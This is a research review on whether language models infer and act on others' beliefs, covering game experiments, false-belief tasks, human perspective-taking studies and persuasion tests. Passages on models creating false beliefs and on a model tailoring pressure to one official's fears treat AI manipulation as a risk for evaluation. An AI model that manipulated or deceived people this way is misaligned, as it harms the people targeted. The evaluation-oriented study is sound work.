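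The separate models may have struggled because they tended to speak as if the other side already had their information. But divided information makes conversation harder for people too, and two people who each knew only one of the limits would also do worse than one writer who invented both. Measuring how much of the difficulty is specific to models would require giving pairs of people the same roles and private facts. Even without that comparison, a smooth dialogue by a single author is no evidence that either character could have worked out what the other knew.

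## Do models act on what others believe?

A person can know what someone believes and still ignore it when deciding what to do. Ruth may know that a visitor has never met Maria and still, out of habit, send him to "Maria's old office". In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to that agent. Psychologists can mostly test people on prediction, because they expect people to use their predictions when they act. Riemer and colleagues argue against expecting this of language models, so a model's answers about Sally may reveal little about how it will treat the people it deals with.

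### Predicting rock and playing paper

Suppose a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always plays rock. A win adds one point, a loss subtracts one and a tie leaves the score unchanged. After a few rounds, the model correctly predicts that the partner will play rock again. If it then plays paper every time, it will finish with nearly 100 points. If it picks its moves at random, it will finish with about zero, because the wins and losses cancel out. Random play is safe against an opponent who may be looking for patterns, but it makes no use of the model's prediction about this partner.

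Riemer and colleagues had several open models play this game against partners that always repeated one randomly chosen move. They measured how far each model fell short of the best possible play:

regret per round = (points from the best play − points earned) / number of rounds

They also had each model predict the partner's moves and calculated what a player would earn by always playing the best response to those predictions. The table shows their figures converted to points per 100 rounds.

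| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Points from acting on the predictions | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 96 | 92 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 95 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained for chat | 92% | 88 | 14 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 95 | 46 |
| DeepSeek R1, small version | 64% | 46 | 93 |

Llama 2 predicted almost every move correctly but earned only about as much as a random player. The learning program in the first row keeps a table of which moves have worked so far. It starts with no information about the rules or its partner, yet it did far better than Llama 2 and Mixtral.

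The high prediction scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers gave the model a record of the game and read off the probabilities it assigned to the partner's next move. Continuing a list that runs "rock, rock, rock" is easy for a language model. When the researchers instead asked Mixtral what the partner would play next, its accuracy fell from 97% to 60%. When they also told it to reason step by step, accuracy fell to 34%, which is no better than guessing. This makes it doubtful that Mixtral had a settled view of its partner and then ignored it.

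The poor play may also have little to do with how well the model understands its partner. In another test, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what the partner's next move would be, and it still earned only about 76 points. When they left out the record of earlier rounds, so that the model had to find the best reply from the payoffs alone, it did worse than a random player. A model that cannot find the best reply to a move it has been told would fail this game even if it understood its partner perfectly.

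The small reasoning model in the last row shows the opposite mismatch. It played as well as the learning program but predicted only 64% of the moves, so it would have earned half as much by following its own predictions. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither predicting well nor playing well implies the other.

This model was less reliable with partners that responded to its own moves. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A tit-for-tat partner copies the player's last move. The reasoning model predicted 89% of this partner's moves but fell short of the best play by 4.8 points a round, while the learning program fell short by 0.2. Playing well against this partner takes planning as well as prediction, because the player's own choice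 determines what the partner does next. Ho and colleagues illustrated this difference between prediction and planning with Harold and the south door.

### Asking for the prediction first

Two years earlier, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar gap in GPT-4, using a game from economics called the Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. They score only if they choose the same event, and whoever prefers it scores more. People who play this game repeatedly often alternate between the two events.

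GPT-4 played ten rounds with a program that alternated between two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite, so their choices matched in only five rounds. When asked to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it read a record of the game as an outsider. When it had to predict the program's move before choosing its own, it alternated with the program from round 6. Assuming it chose its favourite until then, their choices would have matched in eight rounds.

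In the journal version, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) added games with human players and again report better scores and coordination when GPT-4 predicted first. But prompting for a prediction does not help every model. Riemer and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 in the same game, with partners that always made the same choice. Llama 3 fell short of the best play by 1.4 points a round when it simply chose, and by 1.6 or 3.4 when it predicted first, depending on how the researchers obtained the prediction. Even where the prompt helps, the prediction may not be the reason. Two of the models that Sohail and colleagues tested earned more when they predicted their opponent first, although their predictions were no better than chance.

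Newer models have mostly overcome these particular failures. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral all date from 2023. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of repeated Battle of the Sexes games, although GPT-4o did so only moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B hardly at all. GPT-5 has since outscored people at rock-paper-scissors against three kinds of opponent, all harder to beat than one that always plays rock.

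It is still unclear why a model would predict correctly and act badly. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), lists three possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it without prompting, or may represent what the other agent believes without that representation influencing how it acts. GPT-4 improved when it predicted first, which favours the second explanation. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use their knowledge of minds only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem.

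### From what Mary knows to what Mary does

Researchers can examine this suggestion by removing the signs that a problem is about minds. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories that avoid words such as "sees" and "believes". In one of them, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable?

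The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the 21 models. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
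| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Nearly every model recognised that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but many then predicted that she would report it. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is too low to come from guessing, so it must usually have judged people like Mary by facts that only the reader has. Newer models have not steadily closed the gap, as GPT-5 did worse than o1-preview on both of the later questions.

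Telling a model to reason step by step helped only a little. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o's reasoning described what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, and it predicted that he would call animal control. The reasoning covered the neighbour's safety at some length but did not address how he could know about the snake.

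Accuracy improved most when the prompt included the model's own answer to the first question. With this reminder, Claude's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on what people would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether that behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B also predicted behaviour much better, but still judged it correctly less than half of the time. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. Claude, at least, could use the fact that Mary was unaware once it was in the text, but did not reliably infer and apply it unprompted.

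The gap is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because of how Gu and colleagues designed the questions. In every story, someone is unaware of something, so the right answer to the first question is always "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" would do very well on it. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, the smallest model in the comparison, scored 91.8%, while the version with three billion scored 62.1%. The smaller model is unlikely to have understood Mary better. The last question has the reverse problem, since the right answer is always that the person acted reasonably. Adding stories in which Mary notices the mould would show how much of each score is due to these tendencies.

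A reader might also assume that a story wouldn't mention mould unless it mattered to what happened next. But people seem to cope with this, since Gu and colleagues report that people's answers were more consistent across the three questions than the models' answers.

### Creating beliefs by moving people and objects

The strongest evidence that models can act on what others believe comes from Slater and colleagues. Their test, NCP-ExploreToM, reverses the usual false-belief task, in which a model reads a story and reports what a character believes. Here the model receives a list of beliefs and has to create them by moving characters and objects between rooms, putting objects into containers or changing their settings.

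The characters go wherever the player sends them, notice everything that happens in the room they are in, and don't know what happens elsewhere. They never make assumptions. They cannot see inside a container, so they know what is in it only if they saw someone put it there.

One goal is that Olivia should believe that the laptop is in the break room, while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. Everyone and everything starts in the same room. These moves achieve the goal:

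| Move | Where the laptop is | Where Olivia is | Where Olivia believes the laptop is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Olivia and the laptop to the break room | Break room | Break room | Break room |
| Send Olivia to the cafeteria | Break room | Cafeteria | Break room |
| Take the laptop to reception | Reception | Cafeteria | Break room |

If the player takes the laptop away before sending Olivia to the cafeteria, she sees this happen and the plan fails. The player also has to be in the same room as an object to move it, which adds steps.

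Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs. For example, the player may need to make Liam think Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, when she knows it is in reception. The player could let both of them watch the laptop arrive in the break room, send Liam away, and then take Olivia and the laptop to reception. Liam would not know that Olivia's belief had changed.

Slater and colleagues built 120 goals, each combining up to three such requirements, and set every goal in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. Six models attempted the resulting 600 tasks, which were also split among 40 people, 15 each. People had done unexpectedly badly with a text version in a pilot, so participants in the main study dragged pictures of the characters and objects around a screen. To take part, they first had to pass two easy false-belief tasks.

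The next table gives success rates calculated from the counts and differences that Slater and colleagues report. For the last column, the models read a story in which the false-belief goal had already come about, rather than acting to bring it about. To succeed, they had to answer every question about the story correctly.

| Player | False beliefs created | True beliefs created | Questions about false beliefs answered |
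|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 88% | 77% |
| People | 55% | 89% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 77% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 69% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Under 1% | 88% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 86% | 7% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants. It did better than they did on false beliefs and equally well on true beliefs. But even GPT-5 achieved only between 60% and 70% of the false-belief goals that combined three or more requirements.

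False beliefs were harder to create than true ones for people and every model. Slater and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that models may be better at honest tasks than deceptive ones. But the difference was only eight percentage points for GPT-5, compared with 34 for people.

The two Haiku models created true beliefs about as well as people did, but they almost never created a false one. A player can usually give a character a true belief by letting her see how things end up, so a habit of showing everybody everything would be enough, much as Ben's habit of mentioning everything may be enough to win his friend's vote. Creating a false belief requires the player to keep something from one particular character, so success at it is much better evidence of attention to who knows what.

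Sonnet, Opus and Gemini show the gap between literal and functional theory of mind that Riemer and colleagues described. They answered more than 80% of the sets of questions correctly, but achieved fewer than half of the corresponding goals. GPT-5 had no clear gap, but its success on the action tasks was only weakly related to its success on the matching questions. It failed 27% of the action tasks where it had got the questions wrong, and 18% where it had got them right. For Sonnet, those figures were 69% and 48%.

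Sober's reasoning about animals suggests that if a model uses a single representation of who believes what, success in one version should go with success in the other. The two are only weakly linked in GPT-5, which counts somewhat against the idea that it uses one model of the characters for both. But the link may be weak for a more mundane reason. A program wrote the stories behind the questions, while a player who acts can choose its own route to the goal, and that route may be easier to keep track of.

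GPT-5's overall success rate also varied more between settings than people's did. It typically differed from its average by almost five percentage points, compared with one point for people. The goals were the same in all five settings, so a player who worked out who had seen what should have done equally well at the hotel and at the wedding. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on associations between words. But each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks, and a player with a constant success rate of 80% would vary by about four points between sets of that size by chance, which is about as much as GPT-5 varied on those tasks. The evidence is stronger for the models taken together, whose odds of success were 27% lower at the wedding reception than in the government building.

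### Computing a belief and discovering one

GPT-5's success is consistent with the failure of o1-preview and o3 to find out what their targets knew in MindGames, because a player never has to ask Olivia what she believes. She starts in the same room as everybody else, the player arranges all her later experiences, and the instructions explain exactly how those experiences turn into beliefs, so the player can compute her beliefs at every step. In this respect the test resembles REVEALED, where o3 did well, more than HIDDEN, where it did badly. Olivia also always does as she is told, and nothing she wants affects the outcome.

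The studies also tested different models, so nobody knows how GPT-5 would do in HIDDEN or o3 with the laptop. Slater and colleagues could bring their test closer to HIDDEN by letting some characters move around before the player arrives, so that the player has to ask Olivia where she has been before deciding what to show her. If GPT-5's success rate stayed near 80%, its success would not depend on being given every character's history. If the rate fell sharply because GPT-5 moved furniture without asking first, it would be repeating o3's mistake.

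### Do exact rules amount to a model of a mind?

In NCP-ExploreToM, believing that an object is somewhere means having last seen it there. Everything in the test follows from this rule, which is much like the one about Sally's marble. The rule about Sally fails if someone phones to tell her the marble has moved, but the characters in this test cannot phone each other and never guess. A player who applies the rule without mistakes therefore fully understands their beliefs.

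There are good reasons to count this as modelling a mind, if a very simple one. The player has to use the rule in reverse, working from a belief back to events that would cause it, and a record of what usually happens in hotels would help little. The player also has to apply the rule to several characters at once, and to what one of them thinks another believes. Chandra and colleagues wanted a theory of mind to work like a language whose terms combine to describe new situations, and a player that can handle Liam's belief about Olivia's belief has at least a small language of that kind.

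But NCP-ExploreToM ends as soon as Olivia has a belief about where the laptop is. She doesn't go to the break room to fetch it or get annoyed when it turns out to be missing. The test therefore leaves out the effects of mental states, which are central to causal theory of mind, and covers only their causes. Olivia could be replaced with a security camera that keeps a picture of the last place it recorded the laptop, and the same moves would make the picture outdated in the same way. If GPT-5 did just as well with cameras, its skill would be in keeping track of records, which is useful for understanding people but not specific to them.

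SimpleToM tests the step missing here, predicting what Mary does from what she knows, and GPT-5 got it right only 64% of the time. The wording may explain some of the difference, because the goals in NCP-ExploreToM state that Olivia "believes" something, while the stories in SimpleToM avoid such words. One would expect this pattern if models use their knowledge of minds mainly when a task is explicitly about minds.

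Riemer and colleagues define functional theory of mind by what an agent achieves, so the kind of rule a language model uses would matter little to them. They point out that a learner with no model of its partner, such as their own learning program, can in principle behave exactly like one that has such a model.

That is a sensible way to decide whether a model is good enough for a job, but it doesn't show how the model will behave in untested situations. The learning program has to lose some rounds to every new partner before it can adapt. If a partner plays rock because, for example, he has hurt his hand and can only make a fist, someone who understands this can predict his move before the first round and tell when he is likely to stop.

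Looking inside a model while it plays a game could help settle which of these it resembles. Van Duijn and colleagues propose changing a model's representation of another player's belief during a game such as Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and nobody asks them about beliefs. If the model's next move changed to fit the altered belief, the representation would be guiding its actions. They know of no study that has done this with a model acting as an agent.

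## What does success in a social task allow one to conclude?

People are the usual standard for a language model's theory of mind, but they often manage without thinking about other minds. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, seated a volunteer and an assistant on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots, some of which the assistant could not see into. In one round, the volunteer could see three candles and the assistant only the two larger ones. When the assistant asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see, because he didn't know about the third.

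In rounds like this, volunteers reached for the hidden object 23% of the time, and usually went on to move it. They never did so when the hidden slot held something unrelated, such as a toy monkey. The hidden object also slowed them down, from a median of 2.1 seconds to 2.8. In a second experiment, the volunteers put the objects into the hidden slots themselves, so they must have known that the assistant couldn't see them, but they still reached for the hidden object 20% of the time. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* describes a later version in which the assistant had a false belief about what was in the slot. Volunteers did no better than when the assistant didn't know what was there.

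Speakers take similar shortcuts. *Common Ground*, a University of Edinburgh course page, describes an experiment by Horton and Keysar in which a small triangle next to a larger one was sometimes visible only to the speaker. With unlimited time, speakers said "the big triangle" only when the listener could see both triangles. Under time pressure, they stopped adjusting to what the listener could see.

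Keysar and colleagues think listeners often start from their own point of view because it takes little effort and usually works. Speakers tend to choose words that suit the listener, and when a misunderstanding occurs, the other person can often correct it.

*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) disputes that the listeners were ignoring the speaker. Keysar's assistants followed a script, and its words often fit the hidden object better than the intended one. In one case, "the tape" meant a cassette, but the hidden object was a roll of sticky tape. A speaker who knows that he cannot see everything would normally be more precise, so a listener who expects precision may reasonably pick whatever fits the words best. When Hawkins and Goodman ran the game online with scripted instructions, listeners tried to move the hidden object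 in 43% of the critical cases. When speakers chose their own words, the figure fell to 24%, and to 10% without the two sets of objects that were hardest to tell apart.

*The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) proposes that partners share the work of taking each other's perspective, and that each puts in less effort when expecting more from the other. In the experiment, speakers gave more informative descriptions when they knew the listener could see objects that they themselves could not. The script caused many of the errors, but not all. A listener's trust in the speaker's precision could also come from the simple regularity that people usually say enough to be understood.

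### A fast system and a slow one

Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, propose that people have a fast but limited system for keeping track of others, and a slow one that can handle any belief but takes effort. This would explain why people can reason carefully about beliefs but often fail to do so.

Full reasoning about beliefs is demanding because there is no limit in principle to what might be relevant. Suppose a woman reaches for the salt because she sees white grains, thinks they are sugar and wants to sweeten her pie. To explain her action, one has to combine at least what she saw, believed and wanted. Apperly and Butterfill doubt that people can reason this way at the speed of conversation.

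Apperly and Butterfill compare the two systems for tracking beliefs with two ways of judging number. Adults who have no time to count can tell two objects from three, but lose this precision beyond three or four. Infants have a similar limit: at 14 months, they tend to search a box the right number of times after seeing one, two or three objects go in, but only once after seeing four. Counting has no such limit, but it takes children years to learn. A limit like this can therefore show which system someone is using. Apperly and Butterfill expect the fast system for tracking beliefs to register what another person can see, but not how it looks to them.

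The evidence for the slow system is stronger than the evidence for the fast one. People do worse at reasoning about beliefs when another task occupies their memory. Apperly and Butterfill support fast tracking with an experiment in which participants reported how many objects they could see on a screen. Participants were slower when a computer-generated figure could see fewer objects than they could, even in a block of 52 trials in which they were never asked about the figure's view. But *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* suggests that such delays may come from switching between perspectives and keeping them in memory.

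Moore and colleagues suggest that associative theory of mind may correspond to the fast system and causal theory of mind to the slow one. This correspondence doesn't fit language models well, because o3, a reasoning model with ample opportunity to deliberate, still failed against the bot in HIDDEN.

### Is "human-like" the right standard?

If people mostly rely on shortcuts, a model that does the same is behaving like a person. When persuaders in MindGames faced human targets in the HIDDEN condition, both people and o3 asked few questions and chose facts that would almost never have persuaded the bot, so o3's method was humanlike enough by the standard of ordinary conversation.

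Moore and colleagues answer that people can switch to reasoning about mental states when a task demands it. They see theory of mind as the ability to use both quick associations and careful reasoning, each where it is needed. On this view, an artificial task like HIDDEN is useful for the same reason as the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. People rarely need to do this, but their difficulty with it reveals something about how they read.

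The human results only partly support this reply. In HIDDEN, both people and o3 asked the bot far more questions than they asked human targets, but only people's questions were followed by better choices of facts. Many people also failed, so the results show only that some people can do this some of the time.

Moore and colleagues also leave open why people so rarely reason this way when they persuade one another. Such reasoning may be too tiring, or persuasion may not require it. The researchers suggest having the same people play against the bot and persuade human targets. If the best players against the bot were also the best at persuading humans, the ability might be useful even when people aren't visibly using it, for example because it helped them learn which arguments work.

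"Human-like" can mean that a model converses as people usually do, or that it can work out an unstated belief when no easier method would work. Ordinary conversations can show that a model converses like people, but showing that it can infer unstated beliefs requires a test that easier methods can't pass.

### Five checks

The MindGames studies use five ways of blocking those methods or detecting their effects.

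| Check | Explanation of success that it addresses | What could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide what the listener knows and values | The speaker was given the answer | A message that suits most listeners |
| Make excess disclosure costly | The speaker said everything | A fixed habit of praising one option and attacking the others |
| Use a listener who volunteers nothing | The listener supplied what was missing | A routine of asking first and matching facts to the answers |
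| Control for message length | The speaker said more | A more polished or confident message of the same length |
| Score the transcript with a fixed decision rule | The listener was obliging or impressed by style | Any method of finding the right facts, including luck |

An experiment needs several of these at once. For example, when what human targets knew and valued was hidden, they still volunteered it or settled a tie in o3's favour.

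It also helps to run the same task with nothing hidden, as in REVEALED, because a player who fails both versions may not have understood the rules.

The checks can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may fail with the unhelpful bot and still adapt well to someone more forthcoming. Under a fixed rule, a good argument gets no credit if the rule doesn't cover it.

Passing all five would not prove that a model treats beliefs as causes of behaviour either, since it could pass by asking about values and matching facts to the answers. An experimenter could distinguish this routine from causal reasoning about beliefs by changing how the listener forms them. For example, the instructions could describe a listener who distrusts the persuader but believes whatever she reads in the local paper. A persuader who understands where her beliefs come from should get the facts into the paper, while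 one following the routine would keep telling her directly.

### Testing a claim about mentalizing

Sohail and colleagues write that language models showed "clear behavioural and computational signatures of mentalizing", their term for inferring other people's beliefs and intentions. Their claim is about opponents in games, not users, but it is worth examining because their experiments already include several of the checks. The strongest case is GPT-5, which outscored people at rock-paper-scissors against three kinds of opponent.

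GPT-5 could not see how an opponent reasoned and had to infer it from the opponent's moves. It had to commit to one move per round, so it could not cover every option at once, and an opponent that tracked GPT-5's choices could exploit a fixed habit. Each move was a single letter, so message length could not matter. The opponents were algorithms with fixed rules, so GPT-5 could not win through charm or confidence. They revealed only their moves, but GPT-5 saw these after every round without having to ask.

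GPT-5's success therefore shows that it adapted to its opponents, but the claim that it inferred their beliefs rests on the formulas that Sohail and colleagues fitted to the players' choices. In the inspection game, one formula includes a number for how much weight a player gives to the opponent's expectations. People with a higher number switched more often between working and shirking and earned more, as one would expect if the number measures that weight. In the models, these relationships were weaker and incomplete. Sohail and colleagues consider them interpretable only for people, because copies of the same model behave too much alike.

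Their analysis of rock-paper-scissors leaves a similar gap. They estimated how often each player reasoned exactly one step further than the opponent, which should lead to higher scores. For GPT-5, the correlation between this frequency and its score was 0.12 by one method and −0.07 by another. None of the six correlations for GPT-5, DeepSeek and people was significant after correction for multiple tests. Since the human correlations were weak too, the problem may be in the measure rather than in GPT-5.

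The claim also doesn't apply equally to all the models. When they weren't told to predict the employer's next move, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 played the inspection game in a way best fitted by a formula in which the player learns from its own payoffs and ignores the opponent. No learning formula fitted Gemini's play better than one that assumes no learning. The instruction to predict moved all three models towards formulas that track the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, however, it moved DeepSeek from a formula that adjusts to the opponent's sophistication to a simpler one that doesn't.

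The results still show that GPT-5 adjusts its play to different algorithms better than people do. This is a considerable skill, but it is little evidence that GPT-5 understands its users, because it would have to learn their beliefs through conversation.

### Influence and understanding need separate tests

The strength of a success as evidence depends on how often a simpler method would also have succeeded. In terms of odds,

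odds after a success = odds before × P(success if it models the listener) / P(success if it uses a general strategy).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a persuader who models listeners wins 60% of the time, both in open conversation and in HIDDEN against the bot, while a general strategy wins 50% of open conversations. One win in open conversation then multiplies the odds that the persuader is modelling its listener by only 60/50, or 1.2. Against the bot, random disclosure wins at most 7.5% of games, so one win multiplies the odds by at least 8, though this factor would be lower if some fixed habit did better than random disclosure. A high persuasion score in open conversation is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind. Moore and colleagues suggest that such scores may reflect how easily people are influenced more than they reflect theory of mind.

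A model that fails theory-of-mind tests may still have a great deal of influence, as o3 did with human targets, so researchers have to measure that influence directly.

A company that evaluates its model for manipulation before releasing it faces the same choice of what to measure. Average opinion change is the right measure if the worry is a political campaign, because a strategy that works on only half of the listeners can still change many votes. It is less informative if the worry is that a model could pressure one official into approving a payment. A general strategy might fail with that official, but a model that can discover what he fears or wrongly believes could choose its approach to suit him. To detect this ability, an evaluation would need listeners who respond to different messages and whose differences the model cannot see at the start.

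### Where a missed belief does harm

Keysar and colleagues' explanation of why human shortcuts usually work also suggests where a model's shortcuts are acceptable. An error matters less if the other person will notice and correct it. Someone who asks for a script and gets it in the wrong programming language can say so. A clinic announcing new opening hours can send every patient the same message without finding out what each of them believes.

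Tutoring is different because a pupil with a misconception doesn't know she has one, so she can't point it out. Suppose she thinks that a decimal with more digits is always larger. She will correctly say that 0.75 is larger than 0.5, but for the wrong reason. A tutor who praises her and moves on will miss this, while one who wonders how she got the answer could ask about 0.25 and 0.3, which her rule gets wrong. Finding the misconception doesn't always require a model of the individual pupil, since a good set of standard exercises would include such a pair, though no set covers every misconception.

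In counselling, the standard response can do harm. If a woman tells a chatbot that she and her partner no longer argue, praising their progress would be appropriate in most cases, because for most people this would be good news. But if she has stopped arguing because she is afraid of him, the same praise encourages her to stay silent. Asking her what changed would be better than giving a long reply that covers every possibility.

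User satisfaction would be a poor test of either use, since the pupil enjoys being told she is right and the woman may be comforted by the praise. A better test would use pairs of simulated users who send the same first message but have different beliefs or reasons behind it, and score whether the model finds the difference before it gives advice. Human tutors and counsellors should take the same test, because they miss things too, and comparing their results with the model's would show how much its mistakes add to the risks people already face.
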